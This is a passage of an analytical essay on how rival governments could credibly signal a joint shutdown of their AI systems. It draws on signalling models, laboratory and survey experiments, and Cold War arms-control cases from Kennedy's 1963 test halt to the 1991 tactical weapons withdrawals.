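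They call one of these the power-shift problem. A signal sent today has to remain convincing even if the sender later becomes far stronger. In the example above, a penalty of 5 was enough when L was 14. If better AI raised L to 40 while M stayed at 10, the penalty would have to be more than 30. A partial shutdown that lowered an untrustworthy side's payoff by 16 would no longer deter it either, because it could gain 24 by sending the signal and cheating later.

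The other is the type-shift problem. In most signalling models, a state's preferences stay the same, but real governments change, and power may change the people who hold it. Suppose a rival's trust in the present government is 0.90, but there is a 20 percent chance of a new government within a year, and its trust in an unknown successor would be only 0.50. Its trust in next year's government is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 0.82. This is just below the threshold of 0.83, so the present government could fail to reassure the rival even if it is completely sincere.

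Patell and Guest think sunk and installment costs are poorly suited to this situation, for much the same reason that burning money failed. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an attack while it builds strength, so it will accept any cost that a restrained state would accept.

Tying hands might work better, but American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefits. Other countries usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer care. Patell and Guest think breaking a promise would still damage that state's reputation, but probably too little to determine whether it keeps its word.

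They find reducible costs more promising because a deposit doesn't depend on voters' anger or other states' strength. The deposit would still have to outweigh whatever the state could gain by cheating, and a sum that seems enormous now might look trivial after rapid economic growth. Great powers have also very rarely handed over assets on such terms.

A joint shutdown would partly ease the power-shift problem, since a system that is off doesn't add to its owner's lead. The problem returns if either side keeps developing better systems in the meantime. L would then grow while both AIs were off, and a penalty that was big enough at the start might be too small a year later. For this reason, a promise to switch off also needs a promise to pause development.

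The type-shift problem would remain, but it matters less if each side can restart its AI quickly. A minister who could detect cheating by the rival's next government and respond within a day would need to trust the current government for only a day at a time.

### Giving up the choice

Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which remove an option. In their example, the United States might build AI that could not or would not help trample another country. If adversaries were certain of this, it wouldn't matter who was president or how much power the United States had.

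Such guarantees would be very hard to provide. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and people with access to a model's files can cheaply undo its training to refuse. Adversaries would also have to be sure there were no secret systems. Even an AI with a reliable guarantee might help build a successor without one, or invent something its owner could use as a weapon without any AI.

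The equivalent for a shutdown would be to destroy the means of restarting. This would largely remove the hope of stopping now and leading later, but it would also make stopping alone much more dangerous. If it lowered E from −10 to −20 in the earlier example, the side's own trust threshold would rise from 0.83 to 0.91. Being able to restart quickly therefore makes a government more willing to go first but makes its shutdown less convincing. Two governments could avoid this trade-off by switching off reversibly at first, then destroying the means of restarting together once each had checked that the other was off.

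A government doesn't always have to make its rival certain of its restraint. In Patell and Guest's hardest case, adversaries are sure that the United States will get a decisive advantage and would want to abuse it. Real adversaries would probably doubt both, and might expect any American lead to be temporary. In that case, a promise only has to hold until the situation changes, and regular diplomacy could help by giving each new government a chance to renew it.

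Small increases in trust matter most when trust is already close to the threshold. In the earlier example where L was 2, the threshold was 0.56, so a rival with a trust of 0.50 falls just short of being willing to stop. A gesture that 65 percent of trustworthy governments and 50 percent of untrustworthy ones would make is weak evidence, but it would raise that trust to 0.57, just above the threshold.

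## Do such signals work in experiments?

To test Kydd's claim that a suitable first step always exists, Yoder and Haynes ran an experiment with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. Each session had 24 to 43 games. In every game, a computer paired the players at random and made each one trustworthy or untrustworthy by changing what they could earn. In the main round, a trustworthy player got $1 for M, 67 cents for L, 33 cents for R and nothing for E. An untrustworthy player got $1 for L and 67 cents for M. The trust threshold was 50 percent, as in the model.

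Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy (one in three, one in two or two in three), but not their partner's actual type. As the first step, they played a round for 0.2 to 2 times the stakes of the main round. Each player then saw what the other had done, guessed the other's type (a correct guess earned 50 cents) and said how sure they were.

Yoder and Haynes deliberately made success easy. In early trials they had used only the lowest level of trust, and so few players cooperated that they added the two higher ones. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and step size, Kydd's model predicts that every trustworthy pair will stop together in the main round. The players did much worse than that:

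| Chance that a partner was trustworthy | Predicted share of trustworthy pairs stopping together | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| One in three | 100% for first steps of 0.8 and 1 | 20–40% for first steps from 0.4 to 1 |
| Two in three | 100% for every first step | 54% at best, for a first step of 1 |

With all three levels of trust combined, the best result was just over 40 percent, for a first step of 0.6.

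The size of the step did matter in the way Kydd expected. Trustworthy players took steps of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 about equally often but were less willing to take larger ones, while untrustworthy players were much less likely to take a step of 0.4 than one of 0.2. Fewer than 60 percent of the people who took the smallest step were trustworthy, compared with nearly 85 percent of those who took the largest. Partners trusted a player more after a larger step. Trustworthy pairs did best with medium-sized steps, which were fairly convincing and fairly common.

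The signal worked even where the model predicts it shouldn't. When trust is high, the model predicts that untrustworthy players will pretend to be trustworthy by taking any first step except the largest, but many untrustworthy players in the laboratory didn't.

Many trustworthy pairs failed in large part because people often wouldn't go first. Yoder and Haynes calculated when the first step was worth taking, given how the other participants played, and found that trustworthy players refused it 43 percent of the time in those cases. With high trust and a step of 0.6, a player could expect 91 cents from taking the step and 65 cents from refusing it.

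The refusers were also harder to reassure. Seeing a partner take the step raised their trust by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 among players who had taken it themselves. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the others. Risk aversion might explain why someone refuses a good bet, but not why the refusers guessed worse. People behaved much the same at the end of a session as at the beginning, so practice didn't help. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of what rational states must do but may describe how some people think.

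Suppose two trustworthy governments behaved like the most successful pairs, in which both members stopped 54 percent of the time. Each government would stop about 73 percent of the time if the two chose independently, and less often if their choices tended to match. A minister with a trust threshold of 0.83 should then continue even when certain that the rival is trustworthy.

### What happens when one side goes first anyway

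In a 1987 experiment, Plous did not leave the decision about going first to the participants. He compared two strategies for dealing with them, in a prisoner's dilemma and in a perceptual dilemma. One strategy matched what the participants did, and the other cooperated unconditionally for a period before it began matching.

In both games, matching alone kept people competitive in their choices, attitudes and emotions. This counts against the pledge "We will switch off if they do", which is a matching strategy.

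The period of unconditional cooperation drew significantly more cooperation from people in the perceptual dilemma than from people in the prisoner's dilemma. A side that doesn't know which game it is in could therefore learn something about that from how its rival responds to an opening concession. But Plous set up the perceptual dilemma himself, so the experiment can't show how often real rivals are in one.

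Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, spent years testing a more elaborate version of the same idea. The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed this version, called GRIT, in which one side announces a series of small concessions, carries them out and invites the other to respond. *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) used a form of GRIT consisting of a general statement of intent, an announcement before each choice and some retaliation against exploitation.

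How a side words its announcement seems to matter. In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, Lindskold and Finch (1981) had 48 people play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and always in the last ten. After round ten, some participants got a handwritten note offering to cooperate if they did. Others got one saying the writer would cooperate because that was how both would earn the most points, and the rest got no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one increased it more, especially in the last ten rounds, when the opponent was easiest to exploit.

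This agrees with Plous, but the second note both dropped the condition and gave a reason, and either change could have made the difference. There were also only about 16 people per group, if Lindskold and Finch divided them evenly.

A related experiment with 96 people varied who chose first. The results supported the prediction that announced concessions would work even when the participant chose second and could safely take advantage of the opponent. In another experiment, 120 people chose among six levels of cooperation, and adding tit-for-tat to GRIT brought no advantage. Both results might encourage a minister planning a unilateral first step.

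Lindskold's results need some discounting because the conciliatory player in these experiments was simulated and never backed out. Yoder and Haynes had real people on both sides, and too few of them were willing to take the first step. Lindskold's experiments can help predict how a rival might respond to a concession that has been announced and carried out, but they don't show how to find a government willing to make one.

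Some players cooperated even though exploiting the opponent always earns more in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. Presumably they dislike cheating, or see that a partner who feels cheated will stop cooperating. *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation* (2018) studied repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which players differed in their taste for cooperation and weren't sure of their opponent's. These changes increased cooperation compared with the standard game, both in theory and in the laboratory. Doubt about a rival's type can evidently help when players would otherwise be sure the rival was untrustworthy. If players' tastes for cooperation differ, paying a student to be untrustworthy may not fully succeed, which is a complication for Yoder and Haynes, who treated money as equivalent to what players wanted.

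### Do promises help in an assurance game?

Lindskold's notes were backed by actions. Economists have also tested messages alone, in games where both players know that they would do best by stopping together. In 1992, Russell Cooper and three colleagues used payoffs equivalent to 1,000 for M, 800 for L, 800 for R and 0 for E, which give a trust threshold of 80 percent. Without messages, pairs almost never reached M. About half of pairs reached it when one player could announce a choice beforehand, and about nine in ten did when both could.

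In this game a player who continues gets 800 whatever the other does, and so has no reason to lie. Aumann's objection was about games in which L is better than R. When the economists Clark, Kay and Sefton tested such games in 2001, messages were less effective, as Aumann had predicted. But Charness found that promises worked well in games of this kind if the sender wrote the message before choosing a move. These experiments don't settle the argument between Aumann and Farrell, though they suggest that two announcements work better than one.

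None of these players had to wonder whether the other player was untrustworthy, so the results are of little help to ministers who suspect each other's motives.

### Which costs do observers believe?

When motives are in doubt, a costly signal should be more convincing than a promise. Quek tested his four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They all read that country X had threatened to go to war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly, and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

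| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three kinds, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. The averages fell slightly, though this could be chance. Fearon had suspected that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve, and Quek sees some support for that in these results. A high cost was more convincing than none when it was sunk or tied the country's hands, but the difference between no installments and high installments was too small to rule out chance. Only reducible costs, which X would get back by doing what it had said, increased belief whether low or high.

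The four averages in the first column run from 3.11 to 4.45, although the cost is zero in every case and they should be about equal. The wording must have influenced people a great deal. People found a free threat described in the language of tied hands more believable than one backed by a high sunk cost. Ranking the four kinds of cost by reading down a column would therefore be a mistake. Comparing within each row is safer, and there the reducible cost has by far the largest effect, a rise of 1.84 points.

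This fits Patell and Guest's preference for deposits over money already spent. But Quek's participants were judging a threat, and intending to fight is different from intending to leave an AI off. They also knew that X would get the whole cost back, whereas a rival might doubt that anyone would return a deposit of that size, or keep it after a violation.

In Quek's earlier experiments, in 2016, people played signalling games for incentives instead of rating a story. Senders with more resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, so the signal contained information, but receivers gave way equally often with or without it. This seems to conflict with Yoder and Haynes, whose players responded to costlier steps. The size of the cost may explain the difference, since the 2016 signal cost 2 on the same scale of 10, and sunk costs of that size didn't persuade the survey respondents either.

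The nearest large test of a concession, rather than a threat, is a pair of survey experiments in 2021 with about 4,600 American adults. In both, a Russian leader closes some military bases in the Arctic, and respondents say whether the United States should close some too. When Russia began with nine bases and the United States with seven, 18 percent said yes if Russia closed one base and 44 percent if it closed seven. When Russia began with seven and the United States with nine, the difference was much smaller: 37 percent said yes if Russia closed one and 45 percent if it closed five.

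The jump from 18 to 44 percent may not be due to costly signaling alone, because closing seven of nine bases also left Russia the weaker side in the region. This made it safer for the United States to respond, whatever Russia intended. In terms of the two-minister example, the gesture raised E as well as trust. A partial shutdown of an AI could also do both, provided that it removed some of the rival's ability to attack.

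### The same signal to different people

In the same experiments, Americans' reactions to the gesture depended on the Russian leader's reputation. When the United States was the stronger side and the leader closed one base, support for a response was 16 percentage points higher if the leader was known for preferring diplomacy rather than force. When the leader closed five bases, the gap was 12 points, which was not reliably smaller.

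The effect of a signal also depends on the observer's own outlook. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals changed opinions most among people who needed the least reassurance, and drove opinions further apart. The refusers in Yoder and Haynes's game, which did not involve countries, fit the same pattern, since they were slow to trust a partner who had taken the first step.

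In the earlier example, trustworthy governments make the gesture 90 percent of the time and untrustworthy ones 30 percent. An official who starts with a trust of 0.70 should move to 0.88 after seeing it, and one who starts at 0.30 should move to 0.56, so the gap between them shrinks. But if the more suspicious official thinks untrustworthy governments are good at faking and would make the gesture 80 percent of the time, that official moves only from 0.30 to 0.33, and the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.55.

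The second official may be rational. If hostile governments do fake such gestures, the trusting colleague is the naive one. Either way, a minister who wants to reassure a rival's hardliners needs to find out what they think an untrustworthy government would refuse to do.

### What can students show about ministers?

A betrayed student in Yoder and Haynes's laboratory lost 33 cents compared with R and was soon playing someone else, while a minister who stops alone may lose a war. Ministers might therefore be even more cautious than the students, but they would also gain more from a joint stop. The experiments don't include anything like a running AI that its owner fears.

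Yoder and Haynes argue that students probably play less rationally than policymakers. If that's right, the finding that middling steps work best should carry over to policymakers, because it appeared despite the students' mistakes, but the low rates of cooperation may not. They add that many of their participants were studying economics at a highly ranked programme and could follow the rules. Still, experience can have unexpected effects. In one comparison they cite, military officers were less willing than students to do nothing and gathered less information before deciding.

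The students' decision was in some ways easier than any government's would be, because they knew the exact odds that their partner was trustworthy and saw exactly what the partner had done. But it was also harder, because they couldn't talk, choose the size of the first step, put down a deposit or send an inspector. Rival governments could do all of these at once, while these experiments mostly tested one thing at a time. I would be surprised if the figure of 54 percent, or any other percentage here, held for governments.

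Cabinets and company boards also decide as groups, whereas nearly all of these experiments tested individuals. In a large experiment by Kertzer and other co-authors, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed their minds less in response to new information. The experiment tested judgments of resolve, not trustworthiness, but if the same thing happens with trust, a suspicious board will be harder to persuade than its members would be individually, and a government would have reason to send a reassuring signal before the rival's advisers have settled on a view.

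## What happened when states tried to reassure a rival?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to reassure the other by giving up real weapons, or at least the freedom to test them. The psychologist Charles Osgood set out one plan for doing this, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). This is the strategy Lindskold tested in the laboratory.

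### Osgood's plan and an objection to it

Osgood assumed that the United States would always keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate. Within that limit, the plan has five steps:

1. The government declares that it intends to reduce tension through a series of steps of its own.
2. It announces each step in advance, describes it as part of that policy, and invites the rival to respond in some form.
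3. It takes the step on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing, and in a way that the rival can check.
4. It goes on taking steps for a considerable time, even if the rival doesn't respond at once or trouble breaks out elsewhere.
5. If the rival responds, the next step can be bigger. If the rival takes advantage, the government resists firmly on that point and then returns to small steps.

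Osgood compared his plan for a series of concessions to courtship rather than marriage. Each step was to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*. The plan doesn't leave each side waiting for the other to act first, as a pair of conditional pledges would. Persistence also matters, because a rival that dismisses the first concession as a trick has to find another explanation for the second and third.

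Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that a state seeking only security must often make itself more vulnerable to prove it, because a greedy state could copy any safer step.

Montgomery thinks this holds even in the world that Jervis considered safest, where observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and defence has the advantage. Defence then provides so much security for the money that greedy states invest in it too. If 95 percent of trustworthy states and 85 percent of untrustworthy ones would build fortifications, a rival that sees a state build them should raise its estimate of the probability that the state is trustworthy only from 50 to 53 percent. A peaceful state would have to give up much more to stand out. Montgomery concludes that states can reveal their motives safely only when attack and defence look different and neither has the advantage.

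The ministers' AI can attack as well as defend, so it does not meet the first of those conditions. If Montgomery is right, a minister could reassure a rival only by giving up protection.

### Kennedy stops testing in the atmosphere

In *American University Commencement*, a speech of June 10, 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. The Cuban missile crisis had ended less than eight months earlier. Kennedy also asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that he said the American and Soviet alliances both had a deep interest in peace and in halting the arms race.

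The United States gave up little by halting its atmospheric tests. It had finished a long series of them the previous autumn, could still test underground, and could resume atmospheric testing at any time. But Moscow could check whether Kennedy was keeping his word, because a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect.

The Soviet government reacted quickly. Its two main newspapers, with a combined circulation of 10 million, printed the whole speech, and the government stopped jamming the Voice of America's broadcast of it, according to The Diplomat's *Strategic Reassurance an Important Agenda* (2014). The next day it dropped its objection to an American-backed plan to send United Nations observers to Yemen. It also refrained from testing, although according to Russia Matters it never formally announced a halt. Within ten days, the two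 governments agreed to set up a hotline.

On July 25, 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. In the following months, each superpower also announced cuts in its production of material for nuclear weapons.

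In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a trial of ideas much like Osgood's. In his account, gestures that gave up little of military value improved the mood, which made real agreements possible. The exchange stalled in the autumn because of its own success. Western hopes were rising too high, allies (especially West Germany) were objecting, and the administration didn't want to go much further with an election coming.

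There are good reasons to doubt that the speech caused all this. Khrushchev had written to Kennedy before Christmas 1962 that the time had come to end nuclear tests "once and for all", as American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013) recounts. Kennedy's advisers had consulted the Soviets informally before the speech, in which Kennedy announced that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow. The main obstacle had been how many inspections each side would allow to check for secret underground tests. The treaty avoided this problem by not banning underground tests, and both countries carried out more tests after it than before.

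Khrushchev wanted to end testing, so Kennedy probably didn't need to persuade him that a partial ban was better than continuing. But Khrushchev could not be sure that Kennedy believed this about him. Kennedy's speech may have helped by addressing that doubt. He said publicly that the Soviet Union had a real interest in stopping the arms race, and took a political risk at home by saying so. A gesture that carries little risk, such as a pledge, can also be enough for this purpose.

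### Nixon gives up germ weapons

The second, much larger gesture came on November 25, 1969, when President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme and destroy its stocks, whatever the Soviet Union did. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, he offered the decision as an example to other nations and backed a British proposal for a treaty.

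Of the five cases, the germ weapons case is the most like an AI shutdown that nobody can verify, because a germ weapons laboratory looks much like a medical one, and a government that closes it can move the scientists and samples somewhere else.

The Soviet Union could see part of what the Americans did. American and foreign reporters watched the stocks being destroyed. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, and three other officials toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. Petrovsky complained about the "superficiality" of the visit.

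The Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons the following April. American and Soviet negotiators had removed the on-site checks that were in the British draft of the treaty. The Soviet programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities besides its main test site, including at least seven plants that could together begin making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

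What did Soviet officials think the Americans were doing? Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives different answers for different people:

- Scientists in the secret laboratories had to attend KGB briefings, which told them that the United States was still developing germ weapons. Some of those whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had found the briefings crude.
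- Military scientists and planners had few other sources and may well have believed what they heard.
- The most senior intelligence officials "would know" that the American programme had ended, Zilinskas argues, because they saw the raw reports. But this is an inference, since the Soviet documents on the decision are still secret.

The official story was that the government laboratories had shut but their work had moved to universities and private companies. Soviet intelligence found no such site between 1971 and 1992. The Soviet programme continued, whether or not anyone in Moscow took this as evidence that none existed.

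The same problem would limit what a tour could prove. Suppose a Soviet analyst in 1972 thought there was a 50 percent chance that the United States had really stopped. If it had, it would certainly convert its old laboratories. If it had moved the work elsewhere instead, suppose there was still an 80 percent chance that it would convert them. Seeing converted laboratories on a tour should then raise the analyst's estimate only to 56 percent.

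*Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) attributes the suspicion partly to mirror-imaging, in which Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating because they themselves would have cheated. The FBI and the US Army had also been feeding the Soviets misleading information about chemical and biological research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, and without other agencies' knowledge, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

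Historians disagree somewhat about how much harm the deception did. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, reports that it may have reinforced an existing belief. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that it did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. These findings can both be right, because the deception could have strengthened the belief without changing the decision.

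Several influential people wanted the programme for their own reasons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, feared Soviet biology was falling far behind the West, and found that military uses attracted money. According to a remark that may be apocryphal, nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the Soviet germ weapons programme, faced colleagues who thought such weapons were useless to a country with nuclear arms. Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case, since the Americans had apparently reached the same conclusion. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably answered by claiming that the Americans had lied. If so, the accusation was useful to him in that argument, whether or not he believed it.

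Zilinskas calls distrust of Nixon's decision an important factor, but most of the six factors in his final list concern other things, including the scientists' ambitions, the army's desire for new technology, possible wars with the United States or China, and the good chance of keeping the programme secret. A secret weapon was attractive partly because no rival would have prepared a defence against it, which is a reason to prefer leading alone (L) to a joint stop (M). So better proof of the American shutdown might have made the KGB's briefings less believable, but it might also have led some Soviet planners to conclude that they could now lead.

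### Gorbachev stops testing alone

In July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt was to last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined. The United States didn't join, but Gorbachev extended the halt several times and the Soviet Union did not test again until February 1987. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the halt.

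The Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests was a bigger sacrifice than Kennedy's, because it included underground tests and lasted more than eighteen months without the United States doing the same. It was also fairly easy to check, because seismometers in other countries could detect all but small explosions. In the summer of 1986, the Soviet Union also let a private group of American scientists set up instruments near its main test site in Kazakhstan.

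The Reagan administration replied that the Soviets had hurried through their tests before the halt and that it could not verify a ban well enough. It invited Soviet experts to watch an American test in Nevada instead. But its main argument, which had nothing to do with trust, was that the United States had to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, to be sure that the old ones worked and to develop new ones.

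An administration that believed this would have kept testing even if it had been certain the Soviet halt was sincere and permanent. It preferred both sides testing (R) to neither side testing (M), so on this question the rivals weren't in an assurance game. Gorbachev could therefore learn little from continued American tests about whether Washington believed him.

Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing may have worked better on Americans outside the Reagan administration. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year if the Soviet Union also refrained, but Democrats dropped the measure shortly before Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October. Some writers' claim that the halt brought the two governments back to negotiations is doubtful, because arms talks had resumed in March 1985 and the governments had announced the leaders'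 first summit a few weeks before Gorbachev announced the halt.

### Gorbachev lets in inspectors and withdraws troops

Gorbachev's later gestures had much more effect. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet side also gave up the Oka missile, which the Soviet military insisted had too short a range to be covered. According to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, the Oka was one of the Soviet military's most advanced systems.

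Soviet governments had long treated on-site inspection as spying, but American inspectors could now watch missiles being destroyed, visit bases at short notice and stay permanently outside a missile factory at Votkinsk. The inspection system was to last 13 years (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). In *Trust or verification*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine see accepting such inspections as accepting vulnerability. They argue that verification depended on some existing trust, because a government that lets in inspectors has to believe that they won't misuse what they learn.

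Another explanation is American firmness. A retrospective on the treaty in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that the Soviets agreed because the new American missiles in Europe could hit command centres in Moscow without warning. If that is right, even a hostile Soviet government might have signed to get rid of those missiles. The lopsided numbers and the inspections would then be better evidence of changed intentions than the signature.

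On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops over two years, without asking for anything in return. He said it would also withdraw and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and respect other countries' freedom to choose their own systems.

Yarhi-Milo writes that many theorists expect such cuts to be persuasive because a state that gives up military power is less able to fight a war, and so presumably less likely to intend one. Some Americans were not persuaded. Eight days after the speech, the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* (1988) called the cuts "encouraging but vague" and said the Soviet bloc would still have substantial advantages in tanks, planes and artillery. Brent Scowcroft, the new president's national security adviser, said in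 January 1989 that the Cold War was not over, and suspected Gorbachev of trying to divide the Western allies.

The doubts continued after the withdrawals began. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Sunny Day In January* quoted Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, complaining that the Soviets were not disbanding the tank divisions as Gorbachev had promised. The troops and equipment seemed to be going to other units. The Pentagon added that Khrushchev had made even deeper cuts thirty years earlier. This objection was reasonable, because cuts that a much less trusted leader had also made were weaker evidence that Gorbachev was different. A government that moved its AI hardware from one ministry to another would invite Aspin's complaint.

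### Did Gorbachev's signals work, or was he broke?

Kydd interprets Gorbachev's policies as costly signals. A Soviet Union that still hoped to dominate Europe would have given up too much by adopting them, so Western governments were right to become more trusting as the concessions accumulated. The INF Treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the troop cuts each helped build that trust. The most convincing signal came in 1989, when Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in the army.

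The main alternative explanation is economic. Snyder (1988), writing while these changes were happening, attributed them to the need to reform the economy and to the interests of the intelligentsia, Gorbachev's main political supporters. The economic explanation matters for Kydd's argument because a hostile government that could no longer afford its army might also have cut it.

Suppose an American official in 1988 saw a 30 percent chance that Soviet aims had become defensive, and thought a government with defensive aims would make such cuts 90 percent of the time. If the official thought a hostile government would make them only 20 percent of the time, the speech should have raised the official's estimate to 66 percent. If the official thought economic trouble would lead a hostile government to make them 70 percent of the time, the estimate should have risen only to 36 percent.

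Poverty explains some of the concessions better than others. A poor but hostile government has an obvious financial reason to cut its tank forces. It has less reason to let foreign inspectors live beside a missile factory, and still less to give up the countries that separate it from its enemies, although keeping them is expensive too. This is probably why the series of concessions convinced people who had dismissed the individual gestures. Forsberg (1999) argues in *Power, interests and trust* that changes in power and interests can't fully explain the growth of trust. But even if the Soviet Union cut its tanks only to save money, the cuts should have calmed Western governments somewhat, since they made its army less dangerous whatever its leaders wanted.

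It is also unclear how fully the two sides ever trusted each other. *The End of the Cold War*, a study of American and Soviet leaders from 1985 to 1990, asks whether they were confident that the other side meant well. American leaders had reason for doubt. A senior scientist defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed the Soviet germ weapons programme. American and British officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied its existence, though Politburo documents prove that he knew about it.

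Western governments nevertheless kept negotiating, and in November 1990 they signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe. They could verify cuts in tanks by counting them, and even if Gorbachev was lying about biological weapons, each cut they could verify meant they needed less trust for the next agreement.

### Bush and Gorbachev withdraw weapons without a treaty

The last case was the quickest. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove all tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. It would also take its bombers and some of its long-range missiles off alert. Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later, Gorbachev announced similar measures and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. By contrast, the treaty on long-range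 nuclear weapons that the two countries had signed that July took nine years to negotiate.

Bush was in a hurry because a failed coup in August had left the Soviet Union close to collapse, and nobody knew who would control the thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across its republics. Both governments wanted them in fewer places. The United States also gave up little security, because most of its short-range weapons in Europe had been there to stop an invasion by the Warsaw Pact, which had dissolved in July.

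Neither side could check much of what the other did. Satellite images might show trucks or trains leaving a base, but not how many warheads were inside a bunker, and the announcements provided for no inspections. The main aim was still achieved, as all the Soviet tactical weapons outside Russia had been returned there by mid-1992. Their fate after that is much less certain. The Carnegie Endowment (2000) used Russia's record in carrying out the 1991 measures to ask whether Americans would be satisfied with unilateral cuts to the long-range weapons that most directly threaten their territory. In 2004 an American official complained that Russia had still not done everything it had promised.

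Two ministers who both wanted their AI systems off could act as quickly as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1991, but each side risked little then. The United States was hardly less safe if the Soviets kept some nuclear artillery shells, whereas a single hidden AI could matter much more.

### Why some gestures were believed

How much the sender gave up doesn't predict the result very well in these five cases. Nixon gave up a whole class of weapons and the Soviet programme grew, while Kennedy gave up almost nothing and got a treaty. Three other questions separate the cases better. The answers in the table are judgments, and historians could dispute several of them.

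| Gesture | Could the rival check it? | Would a hostile government have done it too? | Did the rival want a joint stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric test halt, 1963 | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| End of germ weapons, 1969 | Only partly | Probably, if it could move the work | Apparently not |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Mostly | Possibly | No |
| Inspections and troop cuts, 1987–89 | Mostly | Some of them, but probably not all | Yes |
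| Tactical weapons withdrawal, 1991 | Hardly at all | Possibly | Yes |

Whether the rival wanted to stop (last column) matters most for whether a gesture led to a joint stop. The gesture failed both times the rival seems not to have wanted one, even though the Soviet test halt was easy to check and lasted a long time. When both sides already wanted to stop and knew it, as in 1991, they did so with very little checking.

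The other two columns matter most when the rival wants to stop but doubts the sender, as the West did in 1988. Gorbachev overcame much of that doubt through a series of different gestures. Most were visible, and a hostile government would have had different reasons to avoid them.

These cases offer some support for Montgomery, who used Gorbachev's arms control policies as one of three historical examples. The safest gestures, in 1963 and 1991, proved little about the sender's motives and succeeded because they didn't depend on such proof. Sceptics dismissed the troop cuts partly because the cuts left the Soviet bloc ahead. The retreat from Eastern Europe persuaded far more people, and it was also the gesture in which the Soviet Union gave up the most protection. But Gorbachev's eighteen months without nuclear tests suggest that a state can't convince a rival just by making itself vulnerable.

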